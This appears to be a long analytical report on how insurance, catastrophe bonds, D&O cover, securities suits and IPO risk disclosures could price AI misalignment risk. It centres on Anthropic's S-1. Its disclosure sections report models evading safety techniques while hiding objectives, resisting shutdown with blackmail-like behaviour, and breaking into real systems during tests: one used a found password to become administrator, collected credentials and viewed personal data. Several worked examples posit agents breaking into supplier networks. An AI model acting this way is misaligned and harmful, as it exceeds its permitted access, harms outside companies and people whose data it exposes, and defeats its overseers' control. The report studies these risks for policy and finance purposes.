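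The calculation depends on the estimate of p. Trout would survey experts, including people at the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts gain points if their answer is more common than the group predicted and lose points if it is less common. For example, if 30 percent of experts put the risk above 1 percent, but the group expected only 15 percent to do so, each expert who gave that answer earns ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69 points.

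People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so under the method's assumptions, answering honestly gives the best expected score. But the method rewards honesty and effort rather than accuracy, so experts who share a mistake can all score well. Developers would also have billions of dollars at stake in the fee, so they could profit by agreeing with each other to give low estimates, even if they lost their survey rewards.

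Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a matching rule called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the public fund supplies $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the public fund adds nothing. The rule favours research that helps several developers but that none of them would have enough reason to fund alone.

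Politics could undo the incentive by keeping the fees too low. For decades, the US National Flood Insurance Program charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt. Frontier developers would have strong reasons to lobby for similar treatment, and the experts' estimates would be easier to dispute than flood maps.

### Catastrophe bonds

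Insurers can pass some extreme losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. Suppose investors put $100 million into a trust for three years. They earn interest on safe securities, and the bond's sponsor pays them another 8 percent, or $8 million, each year. If a defined disaster occurs, the sponsor gets the $100 million; otherwise, the investors get it back. With a 2 percent annual chance of disaster, investors expect to lose about $2 million a year, and the other $6 million is their compensation for taking the risk. Because the money is already in the trust, the sponsor doesn't have to worry about an insurer going bankrupt.

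Most catastrophe bonds cover natural disasters, but the insurer Beazley arranged the first one for cyber risk, worth $45 million, in January 2023. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil have proposed that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds for extreme AI risks. Investors would set the price based on safety tests, incidents and expert forecasts.

Such a bond could pass all three tests of whether a price reflects misalignment. Investors can resell bonds, so the price could fall within hours of news about a runaway model. If several developers sponsored similar bonds, investors would demand more interest from the developers they considered riskier. A developer that became safer could pay less interest on its next bond, though not on one already sold at a fixed rate.

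The bond would need a precise trigger. A hurricane bond can pay when wind speed or insured losses pass a set level, but a court might take years to decide whether a model was misaligned or a person had misused it. A simpler trigger, such as $10 billion of losses involving a developer's model, would allow faster payment, but the bond's price would then combine the risks of misalignment and misuse. Capacity would also remain limited, because all the catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of 2024 came to about $50 billion, and investors would want only a small part of that in AI. The payout would need to go to victims, because a developer that kept the money might have less reason to be careful.

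### Gregory Allen's proposals at CSIS

Allen made four proposals in September 2026, the most immediate of which is a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would copy the aviation system through which pilots report near misses in exchange for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily but would be legally required to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Insurers would still set their own prices, but with better data on how often incidents occur. The data would help most with frequent losses such as deleted databases. If the database left out developers' names, insurers could not use it to charge safer developers less.

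Allen also proposes that state and federal officials review AI exclusions before insurers adopt new versions for AI agents, which Verisk was already drafting in July 2026. The officials would identify the losses that businesses cannot insure. Insurers would have to declare, for each line of business, whether their policies cover AI, exclude it or don't mention it. These steps would not set a price for AI risk, but insurers can start charging for a risk once they have acknowledged it.

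For catastrophic losses, Allen proposes a federal backstop above private insurance and an industry pool. He prefers the layers of Price-Anderson to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a certified terrorist attack. Under that act, an insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums and an $11 billion loss would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the rest, $3 billion in all. The government would pay the other $8 billion. The government charges no premium in advance, though it can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders. Allen cites the AIUC-led report's warning that this arrangement works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard.

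Allen does not say what developers would pay for the federal layer. He wants loss data first, and argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. But if developers and insurers expect the government to bear the worst losses for free, they have less reason to prevent them, even if no disaster ever happens. Price-Anderson's private layers would keep some of their money at stake, but their incentive to prevent losses above those layers would still depend on a fee like Trout's.

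His remaining proposal is to license independent organisations that check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five of them from July 2027. Passing a check would count as evidence in a developer's favour in court. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a developer that passes is not liable for the harms the check covers. Insurers could use the results to set premiums, which would help with the comparison test.

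Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and could police their independence. Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea, sponsored Allen's research. Ohio's version could also give developers less reason to take care, because a developer that passed would expect to pay less for any harm its model caused. If the standard tested for data leaks and cyberattacks but missed deception or reward hacking, the developer would be protected from liability for risks that nobody had checked.

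Some people think insurers need less help than this. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They reasoned that existing policies already pay some claims and that a specialist market is likely to grow, as it did for cyber risk. Their argument is more convincing for a business like PocketOS than for OpenAI, which would need many times its reported $300 million insurance limit to cover even a copyright settlement like Anthropic's.

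## Directors' and officers' insurance

The policies discussed so far mostly pay for harm to customers and outsiders. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when someone accuses a company's leaders of misconduct. After a model failure, the largest D&O claim would probably come from shareholders, who can lose billions of dollars from an incident that cost its direct victims very little.

### The three parts of the cover

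A directors' and officers' policy has three parts, called Side A, Side B and Side C, according to a guide to listings by the law firm Winston & Strawn (2026). Side A pays directors and officers when the company does not, often because it is bankrupt. iLearningEngines, a software company whose investors accused it of misleading them about its AI, filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. Prosecutors indicted its chief executive and finance chief in April 2026, according to *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates. Executives in that position may depend on Side A to pay their lawyers, though insurers can usually stop paying once a court makes a final finding of fraud.

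Side B reimburses the company for paying its leaders' legal costs, settlements and damages. Side C covers the company itself when investors name it in a securities claim. The three parts usually share one limit, so a large settlement by the company can leave the directors without cover. Many companies therefore buy an extra layer that pays only under Side A.

This insurance matters especially when a company first sells shares to the public. The broker Lockton warns in its guide *Navigate your IPO with confidence* (2026) that swings in valuation and mistakes in disclosure can then quickly lead to shareholder suits, which can put directors' and officers' personal assets at risk.

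### How insurers set the price

The expected payment depends on how likely investors are to sue, how likely the suit is to end in a payment, and how much the insurer then pays. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that investors sue a developer, half of such suits settle, and the insurer pays $40 million per settlement:

0.05 × 0.5 × $40 million = $1 million a year.

A company's market value affects the size of a shareholder claim, because the same percentage fall in share price costs investors more at a larger company. Share price volatility affects the likelihood of a suit, because investors rarely sue unless the shares have dropped sharply. The median drop behind the suits filed in the first half of 2026 was 23 percent, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026).

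Insurers also look at past suits against the company and its leaders. In 2020 Tesla disclosed that it had not renewed its D&O policy because insurers had quoted disproportionately high premiums. Elon Musk agreed to cover the directors personally for a year instead.

A new listing adds a further risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. In an ordinary fraud suit, under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on this insurance, notes that suits over new listings are more likely to survive motions to dismiss.

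CRA found Section 11 claims in 22 of 87 AI-related suits. The companies in those cases had lost a median of 82 percent of their peak value, compared with 52 percent in cases that relied on Section 10(b) alone. These losses include falls in the wider market, so they overstate what investors could recover.

### From a model failure to a claim

Suppose a listed developer worth $500 billion has told investors that its agents cannot enter outside systems without human approval. An agent then breaks into a supplier's network and causes $3 million of damage. When the news comes out, the developer's shares fall 4 percent, reducing its market value by $20 billion.

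Investors who bought after the statement and still held their shares when the news broke could sue, arguing that they had paid too much because the statement was false. They would have to show that the statement mattered to investors, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that the correction caused their loss. If they held a tenth of the shares, their loss would be $2 billion. A settlement at 5 percent of that would cost $100 million, about 33 times the damage to the supplier.

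If the break-in had caused $300 million of damage but the same fall in the share price, the investors' claim would be no larger. The supplier would have to claim against the developer or its other insurance, and D&O policies normally exclude claims for bodily injury and property damage. If the developer had instead warned investors that its agents sometimes evade controls, the investors would have a much weaker case, even if the agent had behaved the same way.

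A D&O insurer therefore bases its premium on the gap between what a company said and what investors later learned, and on how far the share price is likely to fall. This gives the developer a weak incentive to make its models safer. In the earlier example, suppose model failures account for one percentage point of the 5 percent chance of a suit. Halving the failures would reduce the insurer's expected payment by $100,000 a year. The developer might get the same reduction by removing a few confident claims about safety from its public statements.

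Vague claims carry less legal risk than specific ones. Courts often treat a phrase like "safety is our priority" as puffery, a statement too general for an investor to rely on. A developer that publishes detailed commitments gives investors more to check but also more grounds to sue.

### When a board ignores a central risk

Shareholders can also argue that the directors failed to oversee the company. In the 1996 Caremark case, a Delaware court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important problems to their attention. They can be liable if they fail to create one or knowingly ignore its warnings. Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware.

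In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. In 2021 another Delaware court let shareholders pursue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

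Model safety is arguably as central to a frontier developer as aircraft safety is to Boeing. But shareholders must prove bad faith, and a developer whose board regularly reviews safety reports would have a strong defence even if the reviews were poor. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risks. Shareholders would have a better case if directors had ignored a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates such a duty by requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

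A Caremark suit is derivative, so shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware law doesn't let the company pay its directors' settlement in such a suit, so the directors would rely on Side A coverage. Damages depend on the company's losses, and the victims of the failure receive nothing from the suit. Still, a Caremark claim gives directors a personal reason to ask about safety, while an ordinary securities suit over one false statement may not.

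### AI securities suits and "AI washing"

Cornerstone Research counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025, and 15 in the first half of 2026. CRA searched more widely and found 21 in 2025. In both counts, most suits concern business promises about AI. CRA sorted its 87 suits, filed between 2021 and March 2026, by what investors alleged, and many suits fall into several categories.

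| Allegation | Suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements about demand for AI products or their results | 67 | CoreWeave allegedly understated its reliance on one data centre supplier |
| Overstated AI abilities ("AI washing") | 37 | Opendoor allegedly said an algorithm set its house prices when people did |
| Hidden limits or failures | 25 | Opendoor's algorithm allegedly failed to adapt when the housing market changed |
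| Inadequate warnings about AI risks | 24 | Reddit allegedly played down the traffic it was losing to Google's AI search summaries |
| Misleading statements about AI research or investment | 19 | LivePerson allegedly diverted resources from its main AI product |
| False claims about testing | 7 | Evolv allegedly hid its role in shaping an outside report on its technology |
| Hidden costs | 6 | Oracle allegedly understated the cost of AI infrastructure |
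| Undisclosed use of AI | 1 | CVS allegedly used AI to deny care to elderly patients |

AI washing means exaggerating what a company's AI can do or how much the company uses AI. Suits over it are usually about a product that did too little, rather than one that did something nobody wanted, as a misalignment suit would be. The 25 suits over hidden limits or failures come closer to misalignment, but 19 of them also allege AI washing. Opendoor's algorithm allegedly failed when conditions changed, like the agent that kept going to the coin's old position. But investors complained about unsold houses and misleading statements, and the alleged failure looks more like ordinary forecasting error than misalignment.

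Investors rarely sue over unsafe behaviour by an AI system. Cornerstone Research lists four suits specifically about autonomous vehicles between 2020 and 2025, and none in the first half of 2026. CRA's sample includes General Motors, whose investors sued over statements about its Cruise robotaxis. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, misjudged the collision, and dragged her while trying to pull over. This was probably an ordinary error rather than misalignment, but investors could bring the same kind of suit if an AI agent misbehaved.

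None of CRA's examples concerns a language model or agent that acted against its developer's intentions. This may be partly because CRA's data end in March 2026 and Cornerstone Research's in June, before developers disclosed the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares during that period, so few outside investors could have lost money on them.

AI-related securities suits settle more often than other securities suits, and courts dismiss them less often, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*. Many recent cases are still open, so early outcomes may not be typical. Average settlements across all securities suits reached a ten-year high in the first half of 2026, according to Rosanes's *Public D&O claims are rising as the market keeps softening* (2026). DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action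 filings are on the rise* (2025) reports that plaintiffs mostly make familiar arguments about disappointing results and poor risk disclosure, and sometimes present attacks on business strategy as fraud claims.

The losses at issue are concentrated in a few companies. In the first half of 2026, AI suits made up 13 percent of the filings that Cornerstone Research tracks, excluding merger cases. But they accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in market value that companies lost around the end of the periods covered by the suits. These figures measure the total decline in market value, and settlements are usually far smaller.

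### Berkley's absolute AI exclusion

In 2025 the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an exclusion, form PC 51380, for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of the matters in the table. The full wording appears in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

| Clause | What it covers | A claim the insurer could refuse |
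|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone's use, deployment or development of AI | Investors sue after a developer's agent breaks into another company |
| 1(a) | Content made or spread with AI | An AI-written press release misstates earnings |
| 1(b) | Failure to spot content that an outsider made with AI | Shareholders blame executives for falling for a deepfake |
| 1(c) | Poor or missing AI policies, procedures or training | Shareholders say the board had no system for overseeing model safety |
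| 1(d) | Breach of a duty to develop, detect or contain AI properly | Shareholders say executives failed to contain a runaway agent |
| 1(e) | Products and services that contain AI | Investors sue over a faulty AI product |
| 1(f) | Promises made by a chatbot | A chatbot promises customers refunds that the company refuses to pay |
| 2(a) | Statements about the company's own use of AI | Investors allege AI washing |
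| 2(b) | Statements about the threat that AI poses to the company | Investors sue Reddit over Google's AI summaries |
| 2(c) | Statements about AI plans, abilities or opportunities | Investors sue over a delayed AI product |
| 3 | Breach of laws on AI or AI disclosure | Shareholders sue after a developer breaks its legally required safety framework |
| 4 | Demands or orders to study or respond to AI risks | A regulator orders an investigation of an agent |

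Clauses 1(c) and 1(d) would remove most of the cover for a Caremark claim about model safety, and clause 2 would remove cover for most AI-related securities claims. The exclusion applies to claims against any insured person, with no exception for Side A. If a developer went bankrupt, its directors could therefore be unable to rely on either the company or this policy to pay for their defence.

Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. It is wider than the definition in the ISO general liability forms, which focus on generative AI. The smoke classifier might fall outside an ISO exclusion, but it would almost certainly fall under Berkley's, as would many credit-scoring programs that companies have used for years.

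Courts might not apply the exclusion as broadly as it reads. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* argues that an exclusion cannot "swallow" the cover the client paid for. That argument would be strong for a frontier developer, because nearly everything it does involves AI. But a court could find that the policy still covers some claims, such as disputes over executive pay, and enforce the exclusion for the rest. Alana McMullin told Carrier Management that D&O and errors and omissions policies might produce the first court disputes over AI exclusions.

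Nobody appears to have published how many policies carry Berkley's exclusion. Carrier Management asked the company about it but published no answer. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study of insurers' filings by researchers at RAND, a research institute. They found Berkley's exclusion in the filings but concluded that most insurers' policies neither include nor exclude AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises policyholders to seek exceptions for incidental AI use or have the exclusion removed.

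### What underwriters ask about AI

Underwriters are asking more about AI. In *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?* (Snape, 2026), Nelson Kefauver of the insurer Intact says that brokers face tougher questions about governance. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers have also narrowed AI cover through application questions, definitions and limited exceptions, often without adding an obvious exclusion. An insurer may be able to cancel a policy that a company obtained by giving false answers about its risks.

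An underwriter could ask about governance, such as whether the board reviews AI use, without asking about misalignment, such as how often a model evades its controls. No D&O insurer appears to request alignment test results in a published application, or to have published a premium that depends on them. D&O cover therefore does not yet pass the comparison test on public evidence, though insurers could take safety into account in private negotiations.

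The two large listings of 2026 provide little more evidence. SpaceX, which combined with Musk's AI company xAI early in the year, included terms in its S-1 that could limit derivative suits and require investors to arbitrate securities claims individually. According to The D&O Diary, insurers may welcome fewer suits but worry that courts will reject the untested terms. It suggests that underwriters focus on board independence, governance and disclosure, and does not discuss the safety of xAI's models.

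SpaceX appears to be underinsured and ready to pay losses itself, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Flying naked* (2026), but this refers to its insurance generally rather than its D&O cover. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed its D&O premium. Even if they had, comparing the premiums would not isolate the effect of model safety, because a high premium could also reflect a huge valuation, a controlling founder or the risks of a new listing.

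### Falling prices and rising claims

D&O prices fell for years while AI suits increased. The broker Aon tracks the prices of primary policies renewed with the same limit and deductible. These prices fell for 16 straight quarters before rising 0.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Primary D&O Pricing Firms Up at Midyear* (2026). The median change in that quarter was zero. In September, Rosanes still described falling premiums and broader terms, even though securities suits had risen 30 percent from the previous half-year.

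Aon's (2026) broader measure, the average cost of $1 million of D&O cover, was 10.7 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Like-for-like primary prices were still falling then, so the increase probably came from changes in which companies bought cover or how much they bought. The increase is therefore weak evidence that insurers had started charging more for the same risk.

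Competition is the simplest explanation for the long decline. The broker Woodruff Sawyer describes a market with plenty of insurers and too few buyers, partly because few companies were going public. Prices have also fallen broadly outside D&O. In the third quarter of 2026, commercial insurance rates worldwide fell for the ninth quarter in a row, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). An insurer that believed AI had made D&O riskier might still have had to cut its price to keep a client.

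Insurers may also expect AI to add less to their costs than the fall in share values suggests. Most securities suits still do not involve AI, and policy limits cap what insurers pay in the largest cases.

Alternatively, insurers may have underestimated the risk. Kefauver warns that litigation costs could take years to emerge, so premiums collected in 2026 may be too low. The rating agency AM Best saw warning signs and expected the market to tighten (Hemenway, 2026, *D&O Market Expected to Tighten Under Pressure, Says AM Best*). If prices rise, AI washing and larger settlements could explain the increase without any change in how insurers view misalignment. Showing that insurers charge for misalignment would require evidence that they quoted otherwise similar developers different premiums because one had safer models.

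## What companies tell investors in their filings

When shareholders sue after an AI failure, their case depends heavily on what the company told them beforehand. Its securities filings matter most, because the company is liable for what they contain and has to describe what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO). In it, the company warns investors about misalignment at length and sometimes in detail, but gives no figure for what misalignment might cost them.

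### Disclosure rules and the reason to warn of everything

Under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares risky. The rule calls for a concise section and discourages warnings that could apply to any business. If the section is longer than 15 pages, as Anthropic's 93-page section is, the company must add a summary of up to two pages.

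A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that courts should assess events that may never happen by weighing their probability against their size, which is close to calculating an expected loss. A 0.5 percent chance of wiping out a $1 trillion company is an expected loss of $5 billion, so a developer may have to disclose a disaster that it thinks is very unlikely.

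Warnings also protect the company. Suppose a developer forecasts that its agents will double its sales, but sales fall after one of them destroys customers' data. If the developer had warned specifically about such failures, a court might dismiss a lawsuit over the forecast. Congress wrote this protection into law in 1995 but left out IPOs, where companies rely on a similar doctrine that judges developed. Neither the law nor the doctrine protects a false statement about something that has already happened.

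Adding an unnecessary warning to a filing costs a company very little. If a paragraph costs $5,000 in legal fees and reduces the chance of a $100 million settlement by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves the company $100,000 on average. Lawyers therefore tend to include every danger they can think of, and investors learn little from the mere presence of a warning. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

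Investors may sue a company that describes a past event as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a bug in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data, but Alphabet, its parent, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Facebook faced a similar suit after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, misused Facebook users' data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue.

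These cases help explain the wording of Anthropic's S-1. The company warns that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The words "have been" make it harder for investors to argue later that Anthropic hid past failures.

The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). SEC staff review whether a company has disclosed what the rules require and leave investors to judge the risk, so the decision doesn't mean that the agency agreed with the warnings.

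### Anthropic's warnings about its own models

The most quoted passage concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In it, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "sufficiently advanced AI systems" that lack appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misuses or weaponises them or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy. The sentence combines misuse with misalignment, and it doesn't state that Anthropic's own models pose such risks.

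Anthropic refers to misalignment more clearly in another sentence, where it warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It lists three possible causes: "misalignment with human intentions, errors in objective specification, or self-preserving behaviors". An error in objective specification means training a model towards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal.

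The table groups the main warnings about model behaviour, drawing on ABC News, Nolan and Mills.

| Anthropic's warning | Kind of risk | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity | Misalignment and misuse | No |
| Models could do harm at scale without human involvement | Misalignment | Only on a small scale |
| Models get around safety techniques, sometimes by hiding their objectives | Misalignment | Yes |
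| Models resist shutdown or behave in ways that resemble blackmail | Misalignment | Yes |
| Models gain access to outside companies' systems without permission | Misalignment | Yes, during security tests |
| Misaligned models could damage Anthropic's own code and research | Misalignment | Anthropic describes it as a possibility |
| Models could help people to build chemical or biological weapons | Misuse | Models have shown relevant abilities |

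The warning about Anthropic's internal work may be the most useful to investors, because it describes a danger outsiders could easily miss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could introduce weaknesses into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models. PocketOS noticed its missing database almost immediately, but Anthropic might not notice such a flaw for months, especially if the same model had helped write the tests for it.

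Anthropic also tells investors that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at hiding their objectives. If the tests become less reliable, a year without reported failures would be weaker evidence that the models are safe. Insurers that base premiums on test results would have the same problem.

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic warns that models may do autonomous work faster than human reviewers can monitor it. Ortutay quotes a related warning that AI, which now contributes to the company's own research, could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

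Anthropic presents safety as a commercial problem too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) describes a September draft in which the company acknowledged that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

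Delaying a model's release could be expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a three-month delay cost the company a tenth of that, it would lose about $1.7 billion. Shareholders would see the loss in the next results but might never learn whether the delay had prevented an accident.

The S-1 was a poor guide to how Anthropic would handle this trade-off. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

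Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The main sentence on existential risk supports him, since it begins by citing concerns without saying who raised them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has been blunter. The State of AI, a news site, quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

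But the difference in tone doesn't prove that Anthropic misled anyone. Hubinger was giving a personal view, while the company's directors and senior officers have to sign the registration statement and can be liable for it. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk used to do Anthropic almost no harm and helped set it apart from rivals, but describing the risk in a securities filing exposes it to lawsuits. Anthropic seems to share this worry. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company warns its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

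### How other developers' filings compare

Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, about 28 percent of the document. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has 38 pages of risk factors in its own S-1, at most 15 percent of the more than 250 pages.

Anthropic's longer warnings could mean that it is much riskier than SpaceX. They could also mean that Anthropic is more candid, has more cautious lawyers, or depends more on AI than SpaceX, which also launches rockets. If investors paid less for shares in companies with longer warnings, they would penalise candour, and a careless developer could gain by writing less.

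The length of a risk section is also a weak measure of how dangerous a company's products are. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk section contains 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 in the IPO filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 in Meta's. Quantinuum's section is more than three times as long as Meta's, but few people would consider its products three times as dangerous. Meta's filing also dates from 2012, long before the company sold anything like a modern AI model.

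Much of Anthropic's section covers risks unrelated to misalignment, including the supply of computing power, the loss of large customers, opposition to data centres, and a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Some of these risks are easier to express in dollars. For example, according to Mills, Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments, and some of its agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls.

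The large listed developers include AI among many risks in their annual reports. Alphabet warned in its report for 2018 that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal problems. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2024 listed flawed algorithms and training methods, and poor development practices that could harm customers or society. Meta's report for 2024 listed harmful content, misinformation, bias, privacy and cybersecurity among the risks of its AI work. These descriptions are broad enough to include misalignment, but they don't distinguish a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that works badly.

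Size partly explains the difference. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so a model failure that cost it $1 billion would be a small loss, and its lawyers could reasonably treat that risk as less important than a threat to search advertising. Anthropic has no comparable business whose profits could cover such a loss.

OpenAI has no public filing yet. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that the company had confidentially submitted a draft by June 2026 but that people now expect its offering in 2027. Its S-1 will be the best comparison with Anthropic's, because both companies sell mainly frontier models.

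### AI warnings across listed companies

The Conference Board, a business research group, studied the annual reports of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index. *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) reports that 72 percent of them disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Companies most often cited reputational harm (38 percent), while 20 percent cited cybersecurity. Many also warned about regulation.

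These categories describe the consequences of a failure better than its cause. A retailer might fear for its reputation because its chatbot insults customers, because a criminal uses AI to impersonate its staff, or because the public dislikes AI. Only the first reason has much to do with the model's behaviour, and even that could be an ordinary error. The 38 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many companies worry about misalignment.

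Smaller companies mention AI less often than larger ones. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), by Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies also paid growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. Of these, technical limits are the closest to misalignment. The researchers found that many warnings were generic or didn't detail how the company was reducing the risk.

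Both studies end before developers disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026, and neither study's main count separates misalignment from other AI risks. Most of the companies buy their AI models from someone else. When a bank warns about faulty AI, it may be describing a risk that a frontier developer created, but it rarely has the information to estimate how likely that developer's model is to fail.

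### Whether the warnings inform investors

A useful warning is specific enough to change an investor's estimate. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured this in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016). They used software to count names, places, dates, amounts and similar details, then divided by the total number of words:

specificity = number of specific details / total words.

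One study found that share prices and trading reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors. Longer warnings would score lower on the study's measure of specificity if the extra words were generic.

Parts of Anthropic's S-1 do well by this standard. Mills describes a passage about four models that gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier conclusion that the behaviour was misaligned, because a model can pursue an assigned task in a way nobody intended.

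An investor can learn from this passage what kind of accident to expect. The investor would also need to know how many comparable tests the company ran to estimate a failure rate, and how much the damage cost to estimate an expected loss. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes broader warnings about models behaving in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways," which give an investor even less information for these estimates.

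Warnings should also change when the risk changes. Anthropic included the break-ins in its S-1 within months of disclosing them. Its risk section had also grown by 13 pages since September, when TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) put it at 80 pages. The extra pages could reflect new incidents, legal developments such as a September ruling against the company in the Pentagon dispute, or a different page layout. Anthropic would have had a reason to mention the break-ins even if they hadn't changed its view of the danger, because the Alphabet case makes it risky to describe past incidents as hypothetical.

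Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes outside the securities rules, give a clearer signal. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Investors can see that the estimate rose, but the labels have no dollar values and describe the most serious harms to the world rather than losses to shareholders.

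Research on other companies suggests that risk factors are informative. Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu found in *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (2013) that share prices became more volatile and trading increased after companies added discussion of risk to their annual reports. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors, and that investors took the disclosures into account. Both samples ended before 2010, and companies have since added many more standard warnings.

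Investors also seem to miss changes in the wording of company reports at first. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each company's reports from 1995 to 2014 with its earlier ones. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but companies that made large changes to their wording went on to have lower returns than companies that made small ones. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Buying the companies that changed little and betting against those that changed a lot earned up to 1.88 percent a month, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

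No one appears to have run these tests on warnings about misalignment, and the results would be weak because so few frontier developers are publicly traded. Anthropic also has no earlier annual report for comparison. If its first annual report discloses new incidents but repeats the surrounding warnings unchanged, the warnings are probably standard text.

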